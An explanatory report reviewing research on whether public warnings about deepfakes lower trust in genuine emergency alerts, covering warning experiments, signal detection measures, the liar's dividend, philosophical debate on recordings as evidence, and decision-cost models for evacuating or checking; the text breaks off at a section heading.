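# Do warnings about deepfakes make people distrust genuine emergency messages?

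## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that someone has made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Convincing fakes of voices and faces are now cheap to produce, and governments, banks and news organisations regularly tell the public so. A deepfake warning is a general message that convincing fakes exist. These warnings are meant to stop people from falling for fakes, but they may also lead people to stop believing some things that are true.

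Suppose a woman gets an order to evacuate on her phone, after years of hearing that criminals can fake official messages. She may leave at once, ring a neighbour first, or decide that the message is a scam and stay home. The question is whether what she has heard about fakes makes her slower to leave or keeps her at home.

In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) argues that warnings about deepfakes could make people distrust genuine emergency messages. He says that once people know fakes exist, they dismiss real evidence more readily and may hesitate at a genuine warning, which leads to deaths in an emergency. He connects this to the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by calling true evidence fake. The worry is reasonable, but Beaty supports it with argument and cites no case of anyone ignoring an alert for this reason.

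In this report, a genuine message is one that really comes from the sender it names. It can still be wrong, and AI may have helped to write it. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that after Hurricane Isaias hit the US Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager asked a chatbot for a graphic of the local wind risk and published the result, which was meteorologically inaccurate. That graphic was genuine, even though it was AI-made and wrong. Experts told Bittle that such use is probably already widespread in state and local disaster departments, so whether AI made an official message is a poor test of whether to act on it.

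### Four causes of doubt

This report asks how deepfake warnings affect trust in emergency messages. In May 2025 the FBI told Americans who receive a message claiming to be from a senior US official not to assume that it is authentic. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) repeated this advice that December and added that people should independently find a phone number for the supposed sender and call it. This is a second-channel check, which means confirming a message by a route its sender did not choose. By July 2026 scammers had made videos of a senior FBI leader that steered fraud victims to a copy of the bureau's own complaints website, and the FBI was advising people to verify what they see or hear before responding. This is good advice about fraud, where pausing does the target little harm, but pausing during a flood is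 dangerous. None of these announcements concerns evacuation orders, so only evidence can show whether people carry the habit of checking first over to them. Beaty wants emergency managers to go further and teach people in advance what fabricated official warnings look like.

A label, unlike a warning, is a notice about one particular item, such as a statement on a video that it is fake, AI-made or authentic. If a county announces that an evacuation text now circulating is a hoax, that announcement is a label, and it is either right or wrong about that text. A deepfake warning gives no information about the particular message someone is reading. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) studies labels on single videos and distinguishes its findings from earlier ones on general warnings and on the mere existence of deepfakes. Results about either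 labels or warnings don't transfer to the other.

People can also grow suspicious just from seeing fakes, without being warned about them. On 29 July 2025, phones around the Pacific Rim received tsunami alerts after an earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast. Beaty writes that within minutes AI-generated videos of giant waves filled social media, many drawing millions of views, while Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, wrongly told users that the alerts had ended.

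The last cause, false alarms, has nothing to do with AI. A false alarm is an official emergency alert that no hazard follows. Washington State's emergency management agency admitted to setting off false tsunami sirens, which caused panic and evacuations, as Whatcom News reported in *WA Emergency Management Takes Blame for False Tsunami Sirens* (2026). Residents may ignore the next siren because of that false alarm, even if they have never thought about deepfakes.

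Outside a laboratory, these causes occur together, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible. Someone on the Pacific coast might have received the July 2025 alert, watched the fake videos, read the chatbot's wrong answer, and then seen only a small swell at the local beach. If that person stays put next time, any of those experiences could be the reason. Confusion could also be the reason. Route Fifty's *COVID-19 messages make emergency alerts just another text in the crowd* (2021) noted, before the current wave of fakes, that little distinguishes an emergency alert from other notifications on a silenced phone, and that people could take one for spam or a scam. An experiment can separate the causes by giving a warning to some participants and not to others, but a survey taken after a disaster mostly cannot. The causes also need different remedies, since rewriting deepfake warnings does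 not fix faulty sirens.

### Belief, checking and action

Doubt can appear in three outcomes. Belief is whether the person thinks the message is true. Checking before acting, which researchers call milling, means looking for confirmation from other people or sources. Protective action is following the alert's instructions, such as leaving or taking shelter.

People can believe an emergency message without acting on it, or act on it without believing it. A woman who receives an evacuation order may believe it but stay because she has no car, or think it is probably a hoax but leave anyway because leaving is easy. Rejecting a genuine message means judging it fake, or not acting on it for that reason. If she calls her neighbour to check and then leaves, she has delayed by some minutes but has not rejected the order. How much the delay matters depends on the hazard.

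British official advice covers both acting on an alert and checking it. The government's web page *About Emergency Alerts* tells people to stop what they are doing and follow the instructions in the alert. Its *Emergency Alerts factsheet* adds that anyone in doubt should go to the official alerts website or ask neighbours, friends or family nearby whether they received it too. People warned that a river will flood overnight have time to do both, but when a nearby earthquake has caused a tsunami, even a short check may take too long.

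Most of the relevant experiments measure only belief. In a typical one, reported in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online read 80 headlines and marked each one true or false. They faced no consequences for wrong answers, had nobody to ask, and didn't have to act on their judgments. If warnings change answers like these, that is a reason to suspect they also affect evacuation, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

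### How genuine messages reach people

How much a recipient can verify depends a good deal on the channel.

Broadcast alerts go to every compatible phone in an area, and nobody has to sign up. In the United States, authorised federal, state and local authorities send them through a federal system to wireless carriers, and the alerts have been used nearly 96,000 times since 2012, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA)*. They have their own attention signal and vibration, and carriers may let subscribers block all of them except national alerts. In Britain, phone masts broadcast alerts to every compatible device in range, and current and past alerts are listed online, according to the government page *How emergency alerts work*. The alerts make a siren-like sound for about ten seconds, even on a phone set to silent, and the owner must acknowledge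 the alert before using the phone for anything else.

A person who receives a broadcast alert can recognise its form at once. The form is strong evidence that the alert is genuine but not proof, because phones display these alerts without verifying who sent them, as Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou (2026) showed in *From Spoofing to Trust*. To confirm the alert, she can look it up on the government's site, as long as she types the address herself. Tapping a link in the alert is not an independent check, because whoever sent the alert chose the link.

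Sign-up texts, calls and emails are harder to judge. The United States has no standard system for them, and outside firms run many of the local ones (The Markup, *How to Sign Up for Local Emergency Alerts Before Natural Disasters Strike*, 2024, since updated). The alerts arrive alongside ordinary messages and scams. The Markup advises people to save the number in their contacts when the first alert or sign-up confirmation arrives. This helps people recognize later alerts, though the FBI lists faking caller ID among scammers' ordinary tricks. Local systems can also change. After a cyberattack in November 2025 on CodeRED, a widely used system, several counties switched suppliers, and their residents probably had to register again. These channels also reach fewer people. When the 2018 Camp Fire destroyed Paradise, California, fewer than 40 percent of residents had signed up for the county's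 alerts, and the authorities sent no broadcast alert to phones.

A siren has no text and doesn't identify its sender, so people who hear it have to turn to another source, such as local radio. In the United States, they can also use the weather radio network, which broadcasts official warnings around the clock, as Salt Lake County Emergency Management describes in *Emergency Alerts & Warnings*. Officials also knock on doors and drive through streets with loudspeakers, where people can at least see who is talking.

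Deepfakes most directly imitate recorded statements, such as a governor's video or a police chief's audio message. Looking for the same statement on the official's own site or from several established news outlets is a better check than studying the face. Studying the face is not reliable, and the FBI acknowledges that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify.

Experiments on deepfake warnings mostly use recorded video of public figures. Their results may not apply to an emergency alert that consists of a short text and a siren sound, with no face or voice to fake.

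### Discrimination and response bias

If people spot more fakes after a warning, they may have become better at telling fakes from genuine items, or they may be answering "fake" more often to everything. Psychologists distinguish these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty.

Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a person tells genuine items from fake ones. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell them apart. Response bias is a tendency to answer "fake" (or "real") regardless of the item. Hubeny and colleagues compute both from the share of true items a person accepts (H) and the share of false items they accept (F).

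d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84. In this version, a higher c means a greater readiness to reject. Researchers who count "fake" answers instead of "true" ones get the opposite sign, so giving the direction in words is safer.

In an invented example, people reject 20 of 100 genuine items and 40 of 100 fakes before a warning, and 30 and 50 after it. An evaluator who looked only at the fakes would report a success, since detection rose from 40 to 50 percent. But before the warning, the share of genuine items accepted (H) is 0.80 and the share of fakes accepted (F) is 0.60, which gives d′ = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. Afterwards H is 0.70 and F is 0.50, so d′ = 0.52 − 0 = 0.52. Discrimination has barely changed and is, if anything, slightly worse. The main change is in bias, with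 c going from −0.55 to −0.26, a clear shift towards answering "fake".

Now let these people judge 1,000 messages, of which 950 are genuine and 50 are fake.

| Invented example | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine items rejected, per 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Fakes rejected, per 100 | 40 | 50 |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| c (higher = readier to reject) | −0.55 | −0.26 |
| Genuine messages rejected, of 950 | 190 | 285 |
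| Fakes accepted, of 50 | 30 | 25 |
| Total errors, of 1,000 | 220 | 310 |

The warning stops people from accepting 5 fakes but also makes them reject 95 genuine messages. It is worth giving only if accepting a fake does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine message. That can be true of a request to wire one's savings abroad, but it seems unlikely to be true of an evacuation order, because obeying a fake one usually wastes an evening and ignoring a real one can be fatal.

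With 500 genuine messages and 500 fakes, the same people would make 400 errors before the warning and 400 after it, so the warning would look harmless. Balanced sets are convenient for researchers (Hubeny and colleagues used 40 true and 40 false headlines), but they hide this harm. A good warning would teach people to reject 50 of 100 fakes while still rejecting only 20 of 100 genuine messages. That would raise d′ to 0.84 and reduce errors in the 950-to-50 mix to 215.

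The invented starting point is not far from what people do. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), one group judged images from special rather than everyday scenarios. They wrongly rejected about 21 percent of the real images and caught about 40 percent of the AI-generated ones. When asked which answer they lean toward if they cannot decide, 89 percent of that group said "AI-generated". But their actual answers leaned toward "real", since they accepted most of the AI images. People's reports of their own suspicion are therefore weak evidence of how they judge. How well people tell real from fake also varies a lot with the material. Studies reviewed in *Is this real?* found that people's accuracy ranged from chance to about 65 percent on still deepfake faces, and from 58 to 89 percent on videos.

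By far the most data come from studies of how people judge news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People told true news from false fairly well, but they erred slightly more towards doubting true items than believing false ones. This may partly result from how researchers choose their items, because three studies that automatically selected recent headlines from media outlets found that people erred towards belief. Pfänder and Altay ask researchers who test interventions to measure the effect on true news as well as false, and to check that an apparent gain in discernment is not just a shift towards rejecting more news of both kinds.

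*Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) independently supports the point about proportions. Its simulations used an information score that rises when people accept reliable items and falls when they accept false ones. Because misinformation is rare in what people see, raising trust in reliable sources improved the score far more than cutting belief in falsehoods. How well this carries over to emergencies depends on the channel. More than 95 percent of broadcast alerts may well be genuine, but the share is surely much lower among unexpected texts that ask for money, so a degree of suspicion that is foolish for alerts can be sensible for those texts.

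## Why a warning could lower trust, and when doubt is reasonable

### Belief as the default

People usually believe what others tell them without asking whether it is true. In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, the deception researcher Timothy Levine (2014) calls this habit the truth default and argues that it serves people well. Most communication is honest, and a person who had to verify every sentence she heard would get little else done.

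The theory describes a sequence of steps, which the woman with the evacuation order can illustrate. She starts in passive belief, accepting the order without considering that it could be fake. Then something may act as a trigger, such as a misspelt street name, a neighbour who calls the message a hoax, or a half-remembered news item about faked alerts. If the trigger is strong enough, she becomes suspicious. She doesn't yet disbelieve the order, but she looks for evidence in her own memory or by asking someone. Depending on what she finds, she believes the order again, decides it is fake, or remains unsure.

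People passively believe most messages. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, cite research in which people considered truthfulness unprompted less than 10 percent of the time. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, applies this theory to AI and points out that misinformation gets through because people don't consider whether a claim is true unless something prompts them to. A deepfake warning is meant to provide that prompt in advance.

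The theory suggests that such a warning should lower belief only somewhat. Levine's *When to believe lies* sums up hundreds of experiments in which people sorted truths from lies. On average they got 54 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also believed more often than they doubted, even though they had been told that some statements might be lies. A warning should also lower belief in genuine and fake messages alike, because it gives people a reason to ask whether a message is fake but doesn't help them tell.

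A warning the woman heard in March should affect her in September only if something about the order reminds her of it. If it does, the theory predicts that she will look for evidence before she rejects anything, so the first sign of a warning's effect should be more checking rather than more refusals.

Tulin and colleagues tested part of this in November 2023 with 897 Canadian adults. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a false news story about Vladimir Putin. Another group saw how the same tools make a poem and a picture of a car built from potatoes, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then viewed eight news items, half genuine and half AI-made, and said whether each depicted event had ever occurred.

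The group that saw the disinformation video answered "fake" slightly more often than the control group. The odds ratio was 1.16, which would turn 50 "fake" answers in every 100 into about 54. Tulin and colleagues found no sign that the effect was confined to the false items, and the video did not improve people's ability to tell true items from false ones. An index of response bias also moved towards "fake", but the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. These results fit the theory fairly well.

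Other results from the experiment fit less well. Participants judged only 46 percent of the items genuine, so they did not show the usual tendency to believe. Tulin and colleagues suggest that years of warnings may have weakened this truth default online. Their choice of items could also explain the result, because they used a pre-test to exclude any that nearly everyone would judge the same way. People who had not previously heard of generative AI were also more inclined to answer "fake" than people who had, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI causes doubt.

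Asking people whether an item is true is itself a trigger for doubt, so the control group had already left the truth default. The experiment therefore measured only the added effect of a warning. In daily life nobody asks this question, so the same warning might have a larger effect, because people are still assuming that messages are true, or a smaller one, because they have forgotten the warning by the time a message arrives.

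### The liar's dividend

In truth-default theory, doubt arises in the person who receives the message, but it can also come from someone who benefits from it. The law professors Chesney and Citron called this the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019). The more the public knows about convincing fakes, the more plausible it sounds when a politician caught on tape claims that the recording is fake. On this account, a deepfake warning does harm even if it makes nobody suspicious at the time, because it makes people more likely to believe such a lie later.

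Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran the first experimental tests in five online studies of 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the studies, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed opponents.

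When the scandal was reported in text, the false claim raised support for the politician. Pooled across the studies, stressing uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first study, about 44 percent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read either claim.

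The claim mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain (0.14 standard deviations), which came from blaming opponents just after the 2022 elections. Stressing uncertainty, the argument most like a deepfake warning, did not help against video in either study where it was tested.

Schiff and colleagues also asked whether people believed the story, with mixed results. Three studies with a loosely worded question found no clear change. In the last study, they asked whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44 percent of those who saw no response believed it, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who read a false claim. Trust in the media did not fall in any study that compared a false claim with no response.

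It is unclear how much this dividend depends on fakes. In one study, claiming misinformation worked better than apologizing by 0.10 standard deviations, but its 0.06 lead over a plain denial could be due to chance. Politicians could deny things long before deepfakes existed, so if a plain denial works about as well, awareness of fakes may add little. Schiff and colleagues note that it is also possible that plain denials now work better than they used to, which their study could not check.

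A newer experiment found that falsely calling a real video a deepfake can help a politician. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and told them that the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the politicians' leadership ability on a seven-point scale, giving those who lied 4.39 and 4.07, and those who apologised 2.97 and 3.01. The lie also made the clips seem more manipulated.

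But an apology confirms that the video is real. The gap between the groups could mean that the lie created doubt, or that the apology removed doubt that was already there. Grohmann and colleagues also calculated that only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings came through the belief that the clip was manipulated. People may just think less of a politician who admits to being drunk at work.

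The results on text matter more for emergencies than those on video, because most alerts are short texts. The closest parallel to the lying politician would be a popular local figure who tells followers that an evacuation order is a hoax. But participants in these experiments did not have to act on what they believed, and the researchers did not vary whether participants had first heard a deepfake warning. It is plausible that warnings increase the dividend, but these experiments did not test that.

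### Do recordings lose their value as evidence?

Philosophers have asked whether people who know about deepfakes are right to trust recordings less. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that they are, because fakes reduce the information that any video carries. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument through Fallis's example of two snakes. The coral snake is venomous, and some harmless king snakes have very similar colouring. The colouring is a reliable sign of venom where only coral snakes live, but a weaker one where king snakes live too, even on a snake that is venomous.

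Suppose a clip of a burst dam is 50 times as likely to turn up when the dam has burst as when it hasn't. Someone who had put the chance of a burst at 50 percent should be 98 percent sure after seeing the clip. If fakes become common enough to cut that ratio to 5, the same person should be only 83 percent sure, though the clip is still good evidence.

Fakes make a type of message less informative only when that type is itself being faked. Thousands of fake videos of politicians do not make broadcast alerts less reliable, as long as hardly anyone fakes alerts. On Fallis's argument, a person who hears that videos can be faked and then doubts an emergency alert on her phone is mistaking a problem with videos for a problem with alerts.

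Harris thinks the threat reaches somewhat further, arguing that the probable existence of fakes is enough to endanger knowledge, even before any turn up. He also describes a problem that matters when time is short. People may realise that they could tell real from fake with some work, but decide not to bother.

The philosopher Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, fears a bigger change, in which people come to distrust all recordings by reflex and give a video no more weight than a person's word. In her view, recordings act as a backstop for what people tell each other. They correct false statements after the fact, as Richard Nixon's Oval Office tape did when it showed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere in the Watergate inquiry. They also keep people honest in advance, since anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. Rini expects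 trust in recordings to break down after a series of public disputes in which a recording seems to settle a matter until someone plausibly calls it a deepfake.

Rini considers the objection that Photoshop did not have this effect on photographs. She replies in part that video and sound grip people more than still pictures do. She adds that people who doubt a recording can ask for a second one of the same event, but machine learning lets a faker produce that one quickly and easily too.

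Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks Rini misunderstands why recordings deserve trust. She treats watching a video as close to seeing the event oneself. He says viewers have always relied on the people who build and operate cameras, and on editors and publishers who follow rules and punish those who break them. Deceptive deepfakes are one more way of breaking the rules, so they make recordings less reliable but don't turn them into a different kind of evidence.

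Habgood-Coote supports this with the history of photography. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph again. A few decades later, American newspapers were still routinely altering the pictures they printed. Trust grew when journalists made accuracy part of their professional identity and turned "fake" into an insult, although faking a photograph had not become any harder. Habgood-Coote also noted that the deepfakes of 2022 looked poor. That is no longer reassuring, but his main argument doesn't depend on it.

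The dispute is about whether trust in recordings depends on how hard they are to fake or on how the people who publish them behave. Habgood-Coote's answer, the second, seems better for emergency messages. These messages have always been easy to type, and people trust them because of who sends them and through which channel. Institutions therefore matter more than image quality, and a careless official sender can damage trust even when no AI is involved.

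Courts face the same problem in practice, because a defendant can claim that almost any video might be a deepfake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) proposes that the International Criminal Court should examine an item more closely only when the objecting party gives a concrete reason to doubt it. Every exhibit would need slow and expensive analysis if the mere existence of AI were reason enough, but a party without experts could never challenge a bad exhibit if judges required proof of fakery first. People could apply much the same rule to emergency alerts. An alert from an unknown number with a payment link deserves suspicion, and the general fact that AI can write alerts does not add much reason to doubt it.

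### When doubt should change the decision

A woman deciding whether to leave her house needs a rough idea of how likely the message is to be genuine, and of how bad it would be to act on a fake one or ignore a real one. She doesn't need to settle whether the message gives her knowledge.

Let p be the probability that the message is genuine, C the cost of acting on a false message, and L the loss from ignoring a true one. If she acts, she loses C only when the message is false, so her expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If she ignores it, she loses L only when it is true, so her expected loss is p × L. Acting is the better choice when

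p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

Only the ratio between C and L matters, so she can measure them in any unit she likes.

Suppose deepfake warnings have lowered her belief in a message from 95 percent to 70 percent, a much larger drop than Tulin and colleagues measured. For an evacuation order, let C be 1, for a wasted evening and some petrol, and let L be 50, because staying could kill her. The threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. For a call in which someone claiming to be a relative asks for money, let C be 10, because she would lose her savings to a criminal, and let L be 2, because refusing a real relative in trouble would usually cause only some delay and annoyance. The threshold is 10/12, or about 83 percent.

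| Message | Belief that it is genuine | Expected loss if she acts | Expected loss if she ignores it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation order (C = 1, L = 50) | 95% | 0.05 | 47.5 | Leave |
| Evacuation order (C = 1, L = 50) | 70% | 0.30 | 35 | Leave |
| Relative's call for money (C = 10, L = 2) | 95% | 0.50 | 1.90 | Pay |
| Relative's call for money (C = 10, L = 2) | 70% | 3.00 | 1.40 | Refuse |

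The same loss of belief reverses the decision about the money but not the decision about the evacuation. The numbers are invented, but the evacuation result holds even if they change a lot. If leaving were ten times as burdensome for her, because she had to close a shop and move animals, the level of belief that justifies leaving would rise only to about 17 percent. So if belief fell from 95 to 70 percent in an experiment, that would not show that sensible people would stay home. The danger is that people don't reason like this, and treat "I'm not sure it's real" as a good enough reason to do nothing.

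A genuine order can still be a false alarm, so she needs the probability that the flood will reach her. Suppose that floods follow only 10 percent of genuine orders. If she is 95 percent sure that the order is genuine, the chance of a flood is 9.5 percent, and if she is 70 percent sure, it is 7 percent. Both are still well above her threshold of 2 percent. But a neighbour on slightly higher ground, for whom L is only 12, has a threshold of 7.7 percent, so he should leave if he is 95 percent sure and stay if he is 70 percent sure. Doubt about fakes can change the decision for people like him, whose chance of a flood was already only slightly above their threshold. Research on how people respond to repeated false alarms is relevant to how many such people there are.

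### The cost of checking

Most people can also check first. Let D be the harm that the delay does if the message is true, and assume for the moment that the check always gives the right answer. Checking then costs p × D on average, and it beats acting at once when

D < C × (1 − p) / p

If she is 70 percent sure the evacuation order is genuine, checking is worthwhile only if D is below 0.43. Since the loss from staying is 50, the delay must raise her chance of being caught by less than about 0.9 percentage points. If she is 95 percent sure, the limit is about 0.1 percentage points.

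If the river will flood in ten hours, spending five minutes on the county's website adds almost nothing to the danger, so she may as well check however much she believes the warning. If an earthquake has just struck offshore and the wave will arrive in fifteen minutes, checking uses up a third of her time. Suppose that delay raises her chance of being caught by 10 percentage points. Then D is 5, and if she is 70 percent sure the warning is real, the expected loss is 3.5 from checking and 0.30 from leaving at once. She should leave, and check once she reaches high ground.

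When a recipient's belief that an emergency message is genuine falls from 95 to 70 percent, the delay she can reasonably accept to check it grows about eightfold. Some extra checking after a deepfake warning is therefore sensible, and researchers shouldn't count all of it as harm.

Checks can also give the wrong answer. An official page may not show the alert yet, or a chatbot may produce a false all-clear, as Grok did during the July 2025 tsunami alerts. If she is 70 percent sure an order is genuine, and checking wrongly leads her to stay home for one genuine order in 20, her average loss from checking is 1.75, even if it takes no time. That is almost six times her average loss from leaving without checking.

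For the relative's call, checking is nearly always best. If a ten-minute delay counts as a loss of 0.1 when the relative is real, calling back on a known number leads to an average loss below 0.1 at either level of belief, far less than paying or refusing outright. She only has to choose between paying and refusing if she can't call back, so a caller who insists that she stay on the line should worry her.

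### What evidence would support each account

If truth-default theory is right, warnings should matter most soon after people hear them, or when something about a message brings the warning to mind, and the extra doubt should mainly lead people to check the message. A good test would send people a genuine message without asking whether it is true, and record whether they look it up and how long they wait before acting. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) warned people about deepfakes and then showed them genuine political video, but measured belief rather than checking or delay. Widespread doubt among people who had met no warning or other trigger would count against the theory. The Canadians' slight lean towards "fake" is only weak evidence of such doubt, because the researchers had asked them to judge.

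The liar's dividend requires a false claim of fakery to work better on people who have heard deepfake warnings than on people who haven't. Researchers could test this by warning a random half of participants before showing them all a scandal and the denial. If the claim works equally well on both halves, or no better than a plain "that isn't true", the warning isn't helping the liar. For emergencies, researchers should have someone call a genuine alert a hoax and measure whether people leave.

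Fallis's argument is about how much people ought to doubt, so evidence about their behaviour can't refute it, but it does provide a standard for judging that behaviour. If trust falls most in the channels where fakes are common and stays about the same for broadcast alerts, people are adjusting sensibly. If it falls equally everywhere, warnings are lowering trust more than the fakes justify.

Researchers could test the disagreement between Rini and Habgood-Coote by observing people's trust in recordings over several years. Rini's account would gain support if, after a few famous disputes, people stopped accepting even recordings from publishers with good track records, and Habgood-Coote's would gain support if people kept trusting those publishers and doubted only anonymous clips. Schiff and Grohmann and their colleagues found that trust in media held steady, which slightly favours Habgood-Coote.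 This evidence is weak because each participant encountered only one or two false claims, and in the American studies that compared making such a claim with staying silent, no more than a third of people trusted the media to begin with.

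## Experiments that warn people and then show them genuine video or news

An experiment can show that deepfake warnings damage trust in true messages only if some participants see a true message. Most early experiments did not include one. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) reviewed psychological research on deepfake warnings and found only one study that included a real video for comparison. They then ran their own test, and a team at the University of Amsterdam ran another with Canadian participants and news items. All three projects found that warned people gave genuine material less weight, but their results differ on whether people also called it fake.

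### A warning above a political clip

The one study with a real video was *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow. They ran two online experiments in the United States in 2020 to learn how warnings about deepfakes affect belief in real video. Political deepfakes were still uncommon then, but alarming articles about them were common. When they searched five popular American news sites in March 2021, they got 11,700 results for articles on deepfakes, and 62.5 percent of these contained words such as "threat" or "danger".

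For the first experiment, an actor played a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before using conventional medicine. The researchers also made a deepfake of the speech by training a face-swapping model on other footage of the actor. They randomly divided 1,396 people into four groups of about 350. Two groups watched the real speech and two watched the deepfake, and one group in each pair saw a notice above the clip. The notice began with "WARNING" and described computer scientists' growing concern about deepfakes, which can convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. It gave no information about the clip itself.

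At the end of the survey, all participants rated how far they agreed that a computer had doctored or faked the video, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The warning raised the average rating by 0.73 points for the real speech and by 0.5 points for the deepfake, a difference that could be due to chance. A useful warning would have raised the rating only for the deepfake. Viewers couldn't tell the two clips apart with or without the warning. In signal detection terms, the warning shifted response bias towards "fake" but didn't improve discrimination.

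Some people decided the video was fake, while others only became unsure. Among those who watched the deepfake, the share who said it was not a deepfake fell from 43.7 to 25.7 percent. The share who called it a deepfake rose by about 11 points, and the undecided share rose by about 7.

Viewers have little to compare an invented politician's words with, so the second experiment used a real politician. Its clip came from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney, a Republican then running for governor of Massachusetts, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. This is an unusual position for a Republican, and the researchers analysed only the 1,925 participants who knew which party he belonged to. About half saw the same warning above the clip. Nobody saw a fake, because the researchers thought it unethical to make a deepfake of Romney.

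The warning raised the average "fake" rating of this genuine recording by 0.26 points. The share of people who called it a deepfake rose from 24.2 to 34.6 percent, and this time the undecided share fell, from 45.9 to 40.6 percent.

Warned viewers also learned less from the clip. When asked whether Romney had ever "supported women's access to abortion", they were 14.1 percentage points less likely than unwarned viewers to answer "true", although they had just watched him promise to do so. Participants also wrote down three facts about him. Warned and unwarned people mentioned abortion about equally often, but the share who described him as pro-choice was 3.1 points lower among the warned. These answers are the closest the experiment came to measuring the practical harm of doubt, because people who reject a true message also lose the information in it.

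Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their experiments. Both used convenience samples of people who happened to be available through an online survey panel. In the first, 4.9 percent of those who saw the real speech without a warning dropped out before the end, compared with 1.8 percent in the other three groups combined. Uneven dropout can create a false difference if, say, the most suspicious people leave one group, but it can't explain this result. Switching every missing person in the unwarned group from the lowest rating to the highest would move the group's average by less than 0.3 points, far short of the 0.73-point difference. The researchers also calculated their confidence intervals using worst-case assumptions about the missing answers.

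The position of the warning is a more serious problem. People usually hear about deepfakes on the news, hours or months before they see any particular video, but participants read the warning directly above the video they were about to judge. They could reasonably have assumed that the researchers put it there because the clip was suspect. If so, the warning worked partly as a label on that clip, although its wording was general. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if a week passed between the warning and the video. Ternovski and colleagues note that the effect might fade with time, but also that people may hear many more warnings in daily life, which could make it larger.

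They also chose clips that viewers would find surprising. A warning may reduce trust less when a clip shows a politician saying what everyone expects. *Synthetic Realities* (2026), a study of how people judge short silent clips, also concludes that how real a video seems depends partly on context and expectation. Using surprising clips makes the result more relevant to emergencies, since a message that a dam is failing is surprising too. But neither clip came through a recognisable official channel, as emergency alerts normally do.

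### A warning some way before the news

Tulin and colleagues separated the warning further from the genuine material. They showed a two-minute video about AI disinformation before a set of eight headlines with pictures, so the video didn't appear to refer to any one headline. Participants first wrote down what they thought of the video. Most said that it scared them and that they didn't know "what to believe anymore".

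Their judgments changed much less than these comments suggest. The odds ratio of 1.16 amounts to about four more "fake" answers per hundred, compared with ten more for the Romney clip. The gap would make sense if a warning does most damage when it seems to be about the item at hand. But the experiments differ in other ways that could also explain it. The Canadians judged headlines instead of video, did so three years later, and were asked whether the depicted event had ever occurred, not whether a computer had made the picture.

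The video may not have had any effect. Tulin and colleagues analysed the same answers in two ways and got different results. The odds ratio of 1.16 comes from a regression on all of the roughly 7,200 answers, and chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 2 times in 100. The researchers also calculated d′ and response bias for each person and compared the group averages. Average d′ was 0.12 for people who saw no video and 0.14 for those who saw the disinformation video, so both groups did little better than guessing. Average response bias leaned further towards "fake" after the video, but chance alone would produce differences that large about 12 times in 100.

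The regression treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is. The person-by-person analysis avoids this mistake, but its scores are crude because each participant saw only four genuine and four false items. The share of genuine items a person accepted could therefore only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. A small shift towards doubt is the most likely reading, but the experiment does not establish it firmly.

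Tulin and colleagues showed one group a harmless video about AI art to test whether the doubt came from the danger in the warning or just from learning what AI can do. The odds of a "fake" answer in that group were 1.11 times those of people who saw no video. The difference was too small to rule out chance, but 1.11 was also too close to the 1.16 for the disinformation video to show that the disinformation video had any additional effect. If learning that AI can make convincing pictures is enough to cause some doubt, more careful official warnings would remove only part of it, because people also learn this from advertisements, friends and using the tools themselves.

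### Relying less on a video without calling it fake

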